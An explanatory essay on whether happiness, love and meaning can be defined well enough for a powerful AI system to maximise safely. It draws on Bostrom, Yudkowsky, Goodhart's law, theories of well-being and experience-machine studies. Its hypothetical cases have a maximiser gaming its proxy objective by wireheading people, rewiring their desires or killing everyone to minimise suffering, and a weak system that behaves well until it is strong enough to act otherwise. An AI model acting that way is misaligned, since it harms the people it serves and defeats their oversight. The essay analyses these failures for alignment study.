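# Can happiness, love and meaning be defined precisely enough to be safely maximised?

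## What writing the objective would require

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems search for actions that raise a score, which their designers either write themselves or train the system to learn from examples. Writing a score for chess is easy because the rules define winning. Nobody has written a score for how well human lives go that everyone accepts. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone could, whether a system could learn one from people instead, and whether a powerful system should maximise any single score.

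The simplest objective is to make people happy. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked what a programmer would have to do to implement it. The programmer needs a function that gives every possible world a number in proportion to the happiness it contains. No programming language has "happiness" as a built-in term, so the programmer must define it. If the definition uses other human words, such as "fulfilment" or "enjoyment of one's potential", those must be defined too, until everything is expressed in mathematical operators and addresses in a computer's memory.

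Bostrom's examples show how such a goal can go wrong even when the system achieves it. If programmers ask a sufficiently capable system to make people smile, they may have jokes in mind, but the system could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, which is quicker and more reliable. If they foresee this and forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the system could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it could implant electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leave them running. John Danaher, who discusses these examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains that programmers would miss such options because human habits of thought screen them out before anyone considers them, and a machine may have no such screen. Bostrom calls the pattern *perverse instantiation*.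 The idea is an old one, found in the story of King Midas and in stories about genies, and according to *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, fiction writers had applied it to intelligent machines by 1947.

Testing may not reveal the problem. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the system is weak, it can do this only by pleasing the sponsor in ordinary ways, with helpful answers, a delightful personality and a steady flow of money. Each improvement in the system pleases the sponsor more, until the system, still pursuing the same goal, becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain instead.

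Bostrom grants the objection that a machine clever enough for brain surgery would know what its programmers meant. The system may well understand that nobody wanted electrodes, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. The strength of this reply depends on how the system got its goal, and Danaher mentions a critic, Richard Loosemore, who thinks the story assumes one style of AI that designers are free not to use. Language models in 2026 usually read a loose request in roughly the intended sense, so any version of the argument that relies on machines being too literal to understand people is out of date. Bostrom's version relies instead on the score. If the score drives the system's choices, correctly understanding what people meant does not by itself change those choices.

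### Terms

*Well-being* here means what is good in itself for the person whose life it is. Philosophers have rival theories of what that is. *True value* is how good an outcome is by the standard people would endorse, whether or not anyone can write that standard down. What parents hope a school will do for their child is an example. An *objective* is the written or learned score that a system works to raise, like the points total in a video game. A *proxy* is an objective that stands in for true value but only partly matches it, as exam marks stand in for learning. A *maximiser* is a system that picks whichever available option scores highest on its objective, as a navigation app does when it sends a lorry down a farm track to save nine seconds.

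*Optimisation power* is how far a system can move the world towards the states its objective scores highest. A civil engineering firm has more of it than a gardener with a hose, because the firm can divert a river to water a field. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, prefer the term to "intelligence" because people associate intelligence with good traits in general. On their account, a system with great optimisation power is skilled at reaching its goals, whatever they are, but need not be modest or honest.

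A weak system pursuing a proxy can also appear to value things that it would abandon if it were more powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, gives the example of freedom in his essay *Complexity of value*. A little more freedom tends to make people a little happier, so a weak system that pursues only happiness may well promote freedom, and an observer might conclude that it values both. A powerful system has better ways to increase happiness, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, so it no longer promotes freedom.

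*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or machines pursue the measure itself. If a call centre pays its staff for each call they close, they will close a lot of calls, some without answering the caller's question. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

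Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a simple model of using a proxy to select for true value. Let S be the set of states the world could be in. A function G gives each state s its true value, and another function M gives its proxy value. A regulator who cannot calculate G sets a threshold c and permits only the states where M(s) ≥ c. A low threshold rules out states that almost anyone would consider bad and leaves many others. As c rises, fewer states qualify, and those that do tend to have a high G but also a large gap between M and G, since either can raise M to the threshold. A maximiser is the limiting case, with c set at the highest value of M that the system can reach.

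Some proxies can be maximised without harming the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases in which maximising the proxy also maximises the goal, cases in which the goal's expected value levels off below its maximum, and cases in which the goal falls to its minimum. An imperfect definition of happiness is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and anyone who claims it is has to argue that it belongs with the bad cases.

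### Three grades of precision

"Precise enough" can mean at least three things, and they are far apart.

A word is precise enough for conversation when competent speakers apply it correctly. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asks who is happier: a millionaire with a loving family who spends his days hiking, surfing and playing with his children, or a prisoner in a maximum-security jail with chronic pain. Nobody hesitates to answer, so "happiness" must refer to something. A measure of happiness must also rank ordinary lives, including lives that are close together, as a survey does when it asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Bostrom's programmer needs a complete ranking, which is even more demanding because it requires a function that scores every state a powerful system could bring about, including states that no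 one has yet seen or thought of.

Knowing how to use the word "happy" doesn't tell us what to measure. As Alexander describes the research of the time, the happiest countries differed depending on the question. Scandinavian countries came first when people rated their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people reported how much positive emotion they felt, and African countries when people said how meaningful their lives were. His explanation is that children learn "happy" from clear cases, such as the millionaire and the prisoner, in which the good things are all present or all absent. These cases don't settle whether the word means satisfaction or feeling, so two people can form different concepts, agree on 99.9% of questions, and discover the difference only when asked to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

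Alexey Guzey's reply, *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, disputes the premise that the components of happiness are correlated. He argues that the most meaningful lives involve a constant fight against adversity, so people give up positive emotion to gain meaning in the middle of the range as well as at the extremes. His claim that the trade is exactly one for one seems unsupported, and the millionaire is a counterexample to it. But if he is even partly right, anyone who builds a measure has to choose between components much earlier in the range than Alexander suggests.

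A good measure of ordinary lives also does not extend to a complete ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant compare the situation to a wind gauge that tracks the wind within its design limits but may read systematically low beyond them, so its record on ordinary days is no guide to its readings in a hurricane. Similarly, when a statistician fits a simple curve to a narrow range of data, the terms left out are too small to notice in that range but may dominate elsewhere. Every happiness survey has covered only lives that people have actually led. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, says more generally that typical outputs of a process are fairly safe from this kind of breakdown, but that optimising too hard takes a system out of the typical range.

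Alexander adds that the measures may end up far apart, like train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then finish on opposite sides of the map. Someone with the strongest grip in the world still has strong arms, but a universe of nervous tissue in permanent euphoria, which might be the best outcome under one moral theory, is an abomination under most others.

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines first learn from examples to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that any machine capable of doing that would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by tiny pictures.

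In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replies that being able to tell two things apart is different from knowing which category each belongs in. Suppose people label photographs of smiles as positive and photographs of frowns, cats and boats as negative. A rule that counts microscopic smiley faces as smiles fits every label, and so does a rule that excludes them. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises, not on the labels alone.

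Hibbard has a fair point, since a good learner does not pick among those rules at random, and researchers can test whether machines generalise as people do. Yudkowsky has two further arguments that do not depend on the counting. The first is that people settle some new cases by fresh moral thought. A machine could not learn from labelled pictures of the living and the dead in ancient Greece whether to switch off life support for Terri Schiavo, the American patient whose case went through the courts, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support and the relevant considerations had never come up. The second is that perfect recognition would not help, because a machine with exactly Hibbard's concept of a human smile could still wire real human faces into that shape.

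*Complexity of value* uses an imaginary dialogue to show what filling in the missing cases by hand would be like. A programmer asks for worthwhile happiness, and the AI proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a convincing simulation. The programmer explains that relationships ought to be real, and the AI then needs to know what a good relationship is. Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example that may still help intuition. It also assumes a disputed point, that none of the programmer's answers can be derived from the earlier ones.

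A complete ranking of states can be wrong about most of them without doing harm, because a maximiser never brings those states about. It can also underrate many good states, provided a good state still ranks highest. The ranking becomes dangerous when it places a bad state that the system can reach above every good one. Yudkowsky's fragility argument is that nearly any small error in the definition has this result. Stronger optimisers can reach more states, so a definition that is adequate for a weak system may be disastrous for a strong one.

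### Three questions for any definition

These requirements suggest three questions to put to every candidate definition of happiness, love or meaning.

1. Does it rank ordinary cases as thoughtful people do?
2. What state of the world scores highest under it?
3. Can the score rise by altering the person or the measure while the life gets no better?

Time spent smiling is a tolerable measure of happiness in ordinary cases. Wedding guests smile more than patients in a dentist's waiting room, although the measure overrates the happiness of shop assistants whose employer requires them to smile. It fails on the other two questions, for the reasons Bostrom gives.

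Muehlhauser and Helm ask what would score highest under more serious definitions. Suppose a programmer defines pleasure by the neuroscience, in which certain "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add pleasure to otherwise neutral sensations. A machine could then rebuild human brains so that lying motionless on the ground produces the most pleasure possible. If the programmer counts any reward signal as pleasure, whether in a brain or a digital mind, the highest-scoring state is trillions of tiny minds with their signals set to the largest number they can hold. Muehlhauser and Helm offer these cases to prompt intuitions and admit that nobody can predict exactly what such a machine would do. Still, the cases show that the highest-scoring state under a scientifically respectable definition can be one that almost no one would choose.

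A machine could raise its score by altering either the measure or the person. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the first with a teacher who changes the grades, so that marks go up although nobody has learned anything. Altering the person is harder to spot. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a machine with the objective of satisfying human desires might do better by rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground than by building a utopia. One person's desires are often inconsistent with each other, and satisfying one person frequently means thwarting another, but rewiring removes both obstacles. Raising a score by acting directly on the reward signal, or on the brain state being measured, is called *wireheading*.

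Many good things, such as therapy and education, also work by changing the person, so the proviso that the person's life gets no better is necessary. To apply it, someone has to judge that life by a standard other than the score.

### The main positions

Jeremy Bentham thought value was simple enough for a person to write down, and reduced it to pleasure. Yudkowsky thinks it is complex, and takes the length of the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake as a sign of this. He concludes that no hand-written goal will do and that a machine would have to learn what people value from them, though he expects that to be hard too. Pluralists hold that goods such as love, knowledge and freedom share no common scale, so no single function can capture them, however long it is. Others think the demand to maximise is mistaken. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*,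 for example, cites Herbert Simon's observation that people look for an option that is good enough and then move on to the next problem.

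## Choosing an account of what makes a life go well

Whoever writes the objective has to choose what it should count before defining its terms. Love might be good for a person in itself, or only because it tends to make people happy, or only if they want it. This choice determines which words need an exact definition. A hedonist has to say precisely what pleasure is but can leave "love" vague, since on that view love benefits people only through the pleasure it brings.

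The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* separates what is good for someone from other kinds of goodness. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but it is not good for the painting, and a gift to charity can be morally good without benefiting the giver. Philosophers usually sort accounts of what is good for people into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and some combine these into hybrid theories.

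Another division is between subjective and objective accounts. On a subjective account, a person's own attitudes determine what is good for them, while on an objective account some things are good for a person however they feel about them. Desire theories are subjective and list theories are objective, but hedonism could be either. If a pleasure is any experience that the person wants to continue, hedonism is close to a desire theory. If pleasure is a particular kind of feeling, it is good for people whether they care about it or not. The division matters here because a powerful machine can change people's attitudes as well as their circumstances.

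Muehlhauser and Helm suggest testing moral theories by imagining an unstoppable genie. It will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone offers it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows orders so literally that it polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. They admit they cannot show that every theory would turn out badly, and they invite readers to test the ones they leave out.

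The genie receives a whole moral theory, made up of an account of well-being and an instruction about what to do with it. Some bad results come from the instruction. For example, a genie told to minimise human suffering painlessly kills everyone. A better definition of suffering would not help, because the instruction would still give the genie no reason to keep anyone alive.

### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains. Jeremy Bentham, a hedonist, measured both mainly by how intense they are and how long they last. Hedonism is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it.

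The Stanford Encyclopedia tests Bentham's version with a soul waiting in heaven to be born. The soul can live eighty very fulfilling years as a human, or live as an oyster, with very faint pleasure, for as long as it likes. If only intensity and duration count, a long enough oyster life must be better than the human one. Some people accept this, but many say they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length.

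A genie that followed Bentham's theory and was told to maximise total pleasure would produce the trillions of tiny minds that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, each with a life something like the oyster's. Maximising the total would let it replace existing people with new minds. Even if the genie were allowed only to improve the lives of people who already exist, it could rewire them to enjoy lying on the ground.

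John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such conclusions by arguing that pleasures differ in quality. He thought the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of animal pleasure, and that people who know both will confirm this by their choices. Critics reply that if nobility makes a pleasure better, then something besides pleasantness is good for people, and Mill has given up hedonism. His amendment would also make the objective much harder to write, since somebody would have to rank every pleasure a machine could produce.

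Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of these worlds as a sign that we value more than pleasure. A hedonist can reply that we would dislike them even if hedonism were true. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to miss it, because they cannot lose themselves in a book or a game while checking how much they are enjoying it. Those who think reading and games are worthwhile in themselves get more pleasure from them, so the belief is useful even if it is false. This reply weakens the dislike as evidence against hedonism, but it doesn't help someone who has to give the genie its instructions, because a machine that can produce pleasure directly can do so without books or games.

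### The experience machine

In the best-known argument against hedonism, *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a person deciding whether to plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, unaware that they were there and convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They would choose two years' worth of experiences at a time from a large library. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay out to look after them. In a 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of one's life, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Nozick asks whether such a life would be the best possible, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

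Nozick expected people to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind, only "an indeterminate blob". And we want contact with a reality that people have not made. He then imagined other machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you'd like to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result that you would have produced. He thought these would still not satisfy us, perhaps because we want to live our own lives, which no machine can do for us.

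In 1989 he added a case that involves no technology. Few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life in which critics only pretend to admire the child's art, the spouse is secretly unfaithful, and the grandchildren fake their affection, even if the child never finds out.

A refusal to plug in to the experience machine does not by itself refute hedonism, because hedonism is a claim about what is good for people, and people can choose badly. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. The argument runs as follows, with the last step taken from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

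1. Life on the machine would feel much better from the inside than life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality, even when they are told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that contact with reality really is good for people in itself.

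If this argument works, hedonism is false, and so is every other theory on which only a person's experiences affect how well their life goes. One such theory is that your life goes well if you believe you have got what you wanted. The argument does not show that pleasure is unimportant, or which of Nozick's three reasons is right.

### Testing the intuition

For decades philosophers relied on their own reactions to the story. *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (Weijers, 2014) reports that 66 of 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students (84%) chose reality when given Nozick's original version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, about a third of those who refused the machine ignored the terms of the story, and 9% said coming out of the tank every two years would be depressing. Others mentioned responsibilities to other people, although the story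 rules these out as a reason to refuse.

Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the story in a 2010 paper. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that there has been a mistake, and that everything you remember was a program a machine fed to your brain. De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates whether they would unplug. Of the 24 who read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only three chose to unplug. Half of those who read that they were really a millionaire in Monaco chose to unplug, as did about half of those who read nothing about their real life.

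De Brigard attributes both refusing Nozick's machine and staying on his own to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, since in both cases people keep the life they know. Weijers argued in an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that this bias best explains the usual refusal. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) makes the case again, adding risk aversion as a second influence and pointing to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment.

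The prison result is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can value reality highly and still prefer a pleasant illusion to a life sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13% without mentioning that this reality was a prison cell. The Monaco result is better evidence, but Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the reversed story does not remove status quo bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Another critic, Basil Smith, noticed that unplugging also means losing everyone you know. In his version, which stressed having to start life again in reality, 71% chose to stay on the machine. Apparent status quo bias may therefore partly reflect attachment to friends and family.

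Weijers tried to design a neutral case. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half on a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, he will not remember choosing, and participants have to say what would be best for Boris himself. This time 54.5% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's version. (Rowland gives the sample as 82, but Weijers's own figure of 77 fits the percentage better, since 42 out of 77 is 54.5%.)

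Weijers changed Nozick's story into Boris's in steps, so we can estimate how much each step contributed to the change of about 40 percentage points in the share of participants choosing the machine. Removing irrelevant details, while still asking participants about their own lives, accounted for about 16 points. Asking about a stranger accounted for another 12, and giving that stranger a past already divided between the machine and reality accounted for 12 more. An earlier run of the last comparison found the same gap, with 45 of 93 participants (48%) choosing the machine for a stranger with an ordinary past and 75 of 124 (60%) choosing it for one with a divided past.

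Only the divided past isolates the effect of the status quo, though choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too. Status quo bias therefore explains between 12 and 24 of the 84 percentage points of opposition to Nozick's machine, or between a seventh and two-sevenths of the refusals. These figures are rough because the samples are small and consist of students. But more than half of the original opposition remains after all the changes, even though Boris's life on the machine would be vastly more enjoyable.

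A narrow majority for the machine does not show that most people are hedonists either. Rowland suggests that many who choose it think contact with reality is good for people but that pleasure matters more. He tested this by making Boris's two possible lives equally happy. Of 81 participants recruited online, 73 chose reality, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equally good. But he asked for their reasons, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

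A more serious objection is that people in Rowland's version give up no pleasure by choosing reality. Even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should then choose reality, in case hedonism is wrong. His result shows that few people are certain that only pleasure counts, but not how much pleasure they would give up for reality. Stevenson (2018) argues in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-Being* that people answer all these stories by weighing trade-offs, and that their answers do not directly reveal what they think is valuable. That would explain why the answers change so much when the amount of pleasure on offer changes.

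People's choices also depend on how the pleasure is delivered. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29% of participants accepted Nozick's machine in a short version of the scenario, but 53% accepted a pill that produced pleasurable experiences. But the pill leaves people in the real world and changes only how they feel about it, so it is more a test of whether people think feelings should fit the situation than of whether they think the situation should be real.

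Professional philosophers do not seem much better than other people at following the rules of the story. In *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, Löhr (2018) found them only slightly more consistent across different versions. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others misread or ignored part of the set-up. One philosopher said they could not ignore "my husband and son".

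Nozick's machine gives every user a richer imaginary life than a hedonistic maximiser would, because a maximiser would include the novel-writing only if that were the most efficient way to produce pleasure. K. Inglis (2021) tested something closer to the maximiser's world, in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies a constant heroin-like high and no virtual world. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, called this a good future that we should try to achieve. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the universal setting may have prompted moral judgements instead of judgements about what is good for each individual. Both kinds of judgement are relevant to choosing an objective for the whole world.

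A hedonist can also concede Nozick's point and amend the theory. Fred Feldman has described a form of hedonism in which a pleasure's value depends partly on whether what the person takes pleasure in is true. This is one kind of *authenticity condition*, a requirement that happiness rest on an accurate view of one's life and, in some versions, on values that are one's own. Feldman's version excludes the deceived artist but not people whose brains a machine has altered so that they delight in lying on the ground, because they really are lying on the ground.

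### Getting what one wants

Desire theories explain the refusal easily. Someone who wants to write a great novel would not get what they want from the machine, only the false belief that they had written one. Much of these theories' popularity comes from economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so they turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices.

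The Stanford Encyclopedia presents the versions as a series of repairs, each in response to a case.

On the simplest version of the desire theory, a person is better off to the extent that their present desires are satisfied. But an angry boy might want to shoot himself to get back at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub, and doing so would plainly not be good for him. The theory should therefore consider desires over a whole life, perhaps by adding up the satisfied ones.

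Derek Parfit objects to measuring how well a life goes by adding up its satisfied desires. He imagines a highly addictive drug that is free and will never run out. It gives no pleasure, but it creates a very strong desire for more every morning, and missing a dose causes quite severe suffering. A person who takes the drug satisfies one more strong desire every day, but had no reason to start taking it.

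A *global* desire theory gives priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, and most people do not want to be addicts. But an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood might choose to remain one, rather than become a cook or a gardener, because he has no idea what the alternatives are like. He might have been better off leaving. An *informed* desire theory therefore counts what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Even this version faces an awkward case, imagined by John Rawls, in which a brilliant Harvard mathematician who is fully informed about her options wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that, if she has no neurosis, counting grass is the best life for her.

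Like Parfit's drug, a genie following a desire theory would change people's desires instead of satisfying the ones they have. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". None of the repairs so far prevents this. If the theory gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, the genie can implant one of those. If it counts only informed desires, the genie can implant desires that people will keep, as the mathematician does, even after it truthfully explains everything to them.

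Requiring desires to be informed could even encourage interference with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that a true desire theory must count only desires that people actually have, so a person who would want classical music if fully informed, but does not want it now, gains nothing from hearing it. A machine that scores points for satisfying informed desires would then score points by giving her the desire as well as the music. That might be a kindness, and good teachers do something similar, so the theory needs a way to distinguish teaching someone to want something from implanting the desire.

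One proposal is to count only desires that people will have, or have had, regardless of what the machine does. An implanted wish to lie on the ground exists only if the machine implants it, so satisfying it doesn't count. But the rule also excludes desires that people grow into. A boy who wants to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer teaching. Since that preference exists in only one of his possible futures, a machine following the rule could steer him into the fire service.

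Muehlhauser and Helm favour a different reply, based on how desires arise. People have desires about their own desires, as when Mary wants cake but wishes she did not. The machine could serve the desires people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had formed them through processes they approve of. Nobody today approves of having their brain secretly rewired, so desires produced that way would not count. This is the best defence of desire theories, but the approval must come from people as they were before the machine intervened, since it could otherwise rewire them to approve of rewiring. Somebody also has to specify which influences count as approved. Muehlhauser and Helm list further open questions, including whose desires to start from and whether different people's desires would converge.

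Aristotle raised a more basic objection to desire theories when he wrote that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire". People want to write a great novel because they think it would be a fine thing to do, not because it would satisfy a desire. Nozick likewise thought contact with reality important whether or not anyone wants it, so Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reads him as rejecting desire theories as well as hedonism.

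### Goods that do not depend on wanting them

Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people in themselves, usually including knowledge, friendship and some form of achievement. Many put pleasure on the list too. Perfectionists, such as Thomas Hurka, think the entries all belong on the list because they develop human nature. Other list theorists think no common explanation is necessary.

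Aristotle described happiness as making life "worthy of choice and lacking in nothing", which is a demanding standard for any list of the goods that make a life go well. If someone claims that only friendship and pleasure make people better off, a critic can refute them by showing that knowledge does too, and philosophers can then add it to the list. But a machine that is already maximising the shorter list will give up any amount of knowledge for any gain in friendship or pleasure.

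Muehlhauser and Helm do not apply their test to list theories, though they name perfectionism among the theories they leave to the reader. If the genie's list contained knowledge, friendship and achievement, it might make everyone study for sixteen hours a day, find friends for hermits, and set compulsory challenges for anyone who seems idle. Everyone could score highly and still hate their lives. The genie would also look for the easiest way to satisfy each entry. If any true belief counts as knowledge, memorising a telephone directory is an efficient way to gain a lot of it.

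Critics usually object that list theories are elitist, because they count some things as good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives several replies. The theory might be both elitist and true. A list can include autonomy, so that running one's own life is part of what makes it go well. And an account of what is good for people does not imply that anyone may force it on them, so a person can hold an elitist view of well-being and still oppose all interference in other people's lives.

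That last reply works for governments, which can recognise something as good and still leave people alone. A maximiser leaves people alone only if its objective requires it. Adding autonomy to the list of goods helps only to the extent that autonomy outweighs what the machine could gain by overriding it, and the other goods on the list may together outweigh autonomy.

A more direct response is to adopt a hybrid theory, on which a listed good benefits a person only if they also enjoy it or want it. Parfit, Joseph Raz, Susan Wolf and Robert Adams have each explored theories of this kind. They satisfy the *resonance constraint*, the principle that something can make a person better off only if they have some favourable attitude towards it, or would have one under suitable conditions such as being well informed. On a hybrid theory, the hermit gains nothing from friends he does not want. The person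 lying blissfully on the ground doesn't benefit either, because lying there is not on the list.

Under a hybrid theory, a maximiser has to supply both a listed good and a favourable attitude towards it, but it can still manufacture the attitude. It could pick the good that is easiest to supply, perhaps some easily taught branch of knowledge, and alter people until they love it. This outcome is less disturbing than the others, since these people would know something worth knowing and enjoy knowing it. Some list theorists would say that turning a grass-counter into an enthusiastic biologist does her a favour. Whether it does depends on whether endorsement has to be a person's own, which is the problem of implanted desires again. A hybrid theory also needs an exact list and an exact account of enjoyment or wanting, so whoever writes the objective has more to define than under any of the other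 three families.

### Why the choice matters more with better technology

Most people who work to improve lives never have to choose between these theories. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that this is because of present conditions, not the theories themselves. People are now usually helped by being given things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money, education and health. The objective goods that people say they want usually improve their experiences too. A hedonist, a desire theorist and a list theorist can therefore all support the same vaccination programme.

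These connections would no longer hold in a civilisation that could design minds. It could create beings in constant bliss who had no knowledge, friendship or beauty, or beings whose every preference was satisfied but who felt very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which experience bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective list theory, such a future might lack almost everything of value. Conversely, if only experience matters, a future of people striving, learning and loving one another might waste enormous resources that could have supported happiness machines.

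They argue that the future could fall far short of what was possible even if no one is cruel or careless. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with diverse cultures, no war and hardly any suffering. A mistaken view of well-being is one of several errors that could cause the shortfall, along with mistakes about population size and the treatment of digital minds.

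Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 chance of the better one or near-term extinction is preferable to the other for certain. Saying that happiness machines lose "almost everything of value" therefore means that we should give up a guaranteed future of happiness machines for a small chance of something better, even at a very high risk of extinction. A list theorist need not agree. If pleasure is on the list, a world of bliss contains a vast amount of one listed good, and how much value it has lost depends on how the theorist weighs the goods. A civilisation might also divide its resources between several ways of life, so that no theory's followers lost everything.

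These objections do more to reduce the loss than to resolve the disagreement. A maximiser with a single theory as its objective would have no reason to divide resources between the theories. Some philosophers also think different accounts of well-being apply to different kinds of being, perhaps one to humans and another to other animals. If they are right, a correct account for humans would not settle what is good for a newly designed mind, and in choosing what kind of mind to make, its designers would also choose what kind of good it could have.

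The present agreement between the theories also makes it hard to tell which one a system follows. Recommendations for vaccinations, schools and shorter hospital waiting lists fit all of them equally well. Telling the theories apart would require asking the system about cases such as Parfit's drug or the happiness machines, where people's own judgements are least settled.

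## Defining happiness

On almost any account of well-being, whoever writes the objective will need to define happiness. Even a desire theorist will, because being happy is one of the most common things people want.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates two senses of the word. In one sense, a happy life is a life that goes well for the person living it, so people who disagree about what is good for a person will also disagree about whether Genghis Khan had a happy life. In the other sense, happiness is a state of mind, like depression or tranquillity, and whether it is worth having is a separate question. Only the second sense is useful here, because a programmer who defines happiness as a life that goes well still has to define what makes a life go well.

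Philosophers have three main accounts of happiness as a state of mind. Hedonists identify it with a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, but they need not claim that happiness is the only thing good for people. Daniel Haybron identifies it with a person's lasting emotional condition, roughly the opposite of being depressed or anxious. L. W. Sumner identifies it with satisfaction with one's life as a whole. The psychologist Ed Diener built the best-known questionnaire for life satisfaction, though he treated life satisfaction as one part of a broader "subjective well-being" that also includes pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

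An ordinary person can be happy on one of the three accounts but not on another. A deeply distressed woman might keep so busy that most of her day is pleasant, and break down in tears only in occasional quiet moments. She is happy on the hedonist's definition but not on Haybron's. An artist might be miserable most of the time but wholeheartedly endorse the life she has chosen. She is happy only on Sumner's definition.

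### What pleasant experiences have in common

Calculating the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience requires knowing which experiences are pleasant and how pleasant each one is. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, lists the pressure of a massage, the taste of a freshly opened beer and the smell of baking bread, which are all pleasant but do not seem to feel alike. Philosophers call this the *heterogeneity problem*.

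*Felt-quality* theorists answer that pleasant experiences do share a feeling. Some think it is a separate sensation that accompanies the taste or the smell. Others compare pleasantness to loudness, which every sound has to some degree, or to colour, which red things and blue things have in different forms. Heathwood thinks experience does not support the theory. He adds that it does not explain why pleasure and pain are opposites, since two felt qualities, such as the sounds of middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, need not be opposites.

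Heathwood's own view is an *attitude* theory, on which a sensation is pleasant because of how the person regards it. In its first version, a sensation is a pleasure if the person feeling it wants to feel it. But someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want to feel the painful sting because it shows that the alcohol is working. Heathwood therefore counts only sensations that people want for their own sake. Pleasure and pain are then opposites because wanting something is the opposite of wanting it not to happen. They also share a scale, the strength of the desire or aversion. Subtracting pain from pleasure requires a common scale.

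Pallies argues in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure* that these theories face a problem whether or not the attitude they appeal to comes with a particular feeling. If it doesn't, an experience that feels like agony could count as bliss if the person had the right attitude to it. If it does, pleasures have a feeling in common after all, and attitude theorists lose their main objection to the rival view.

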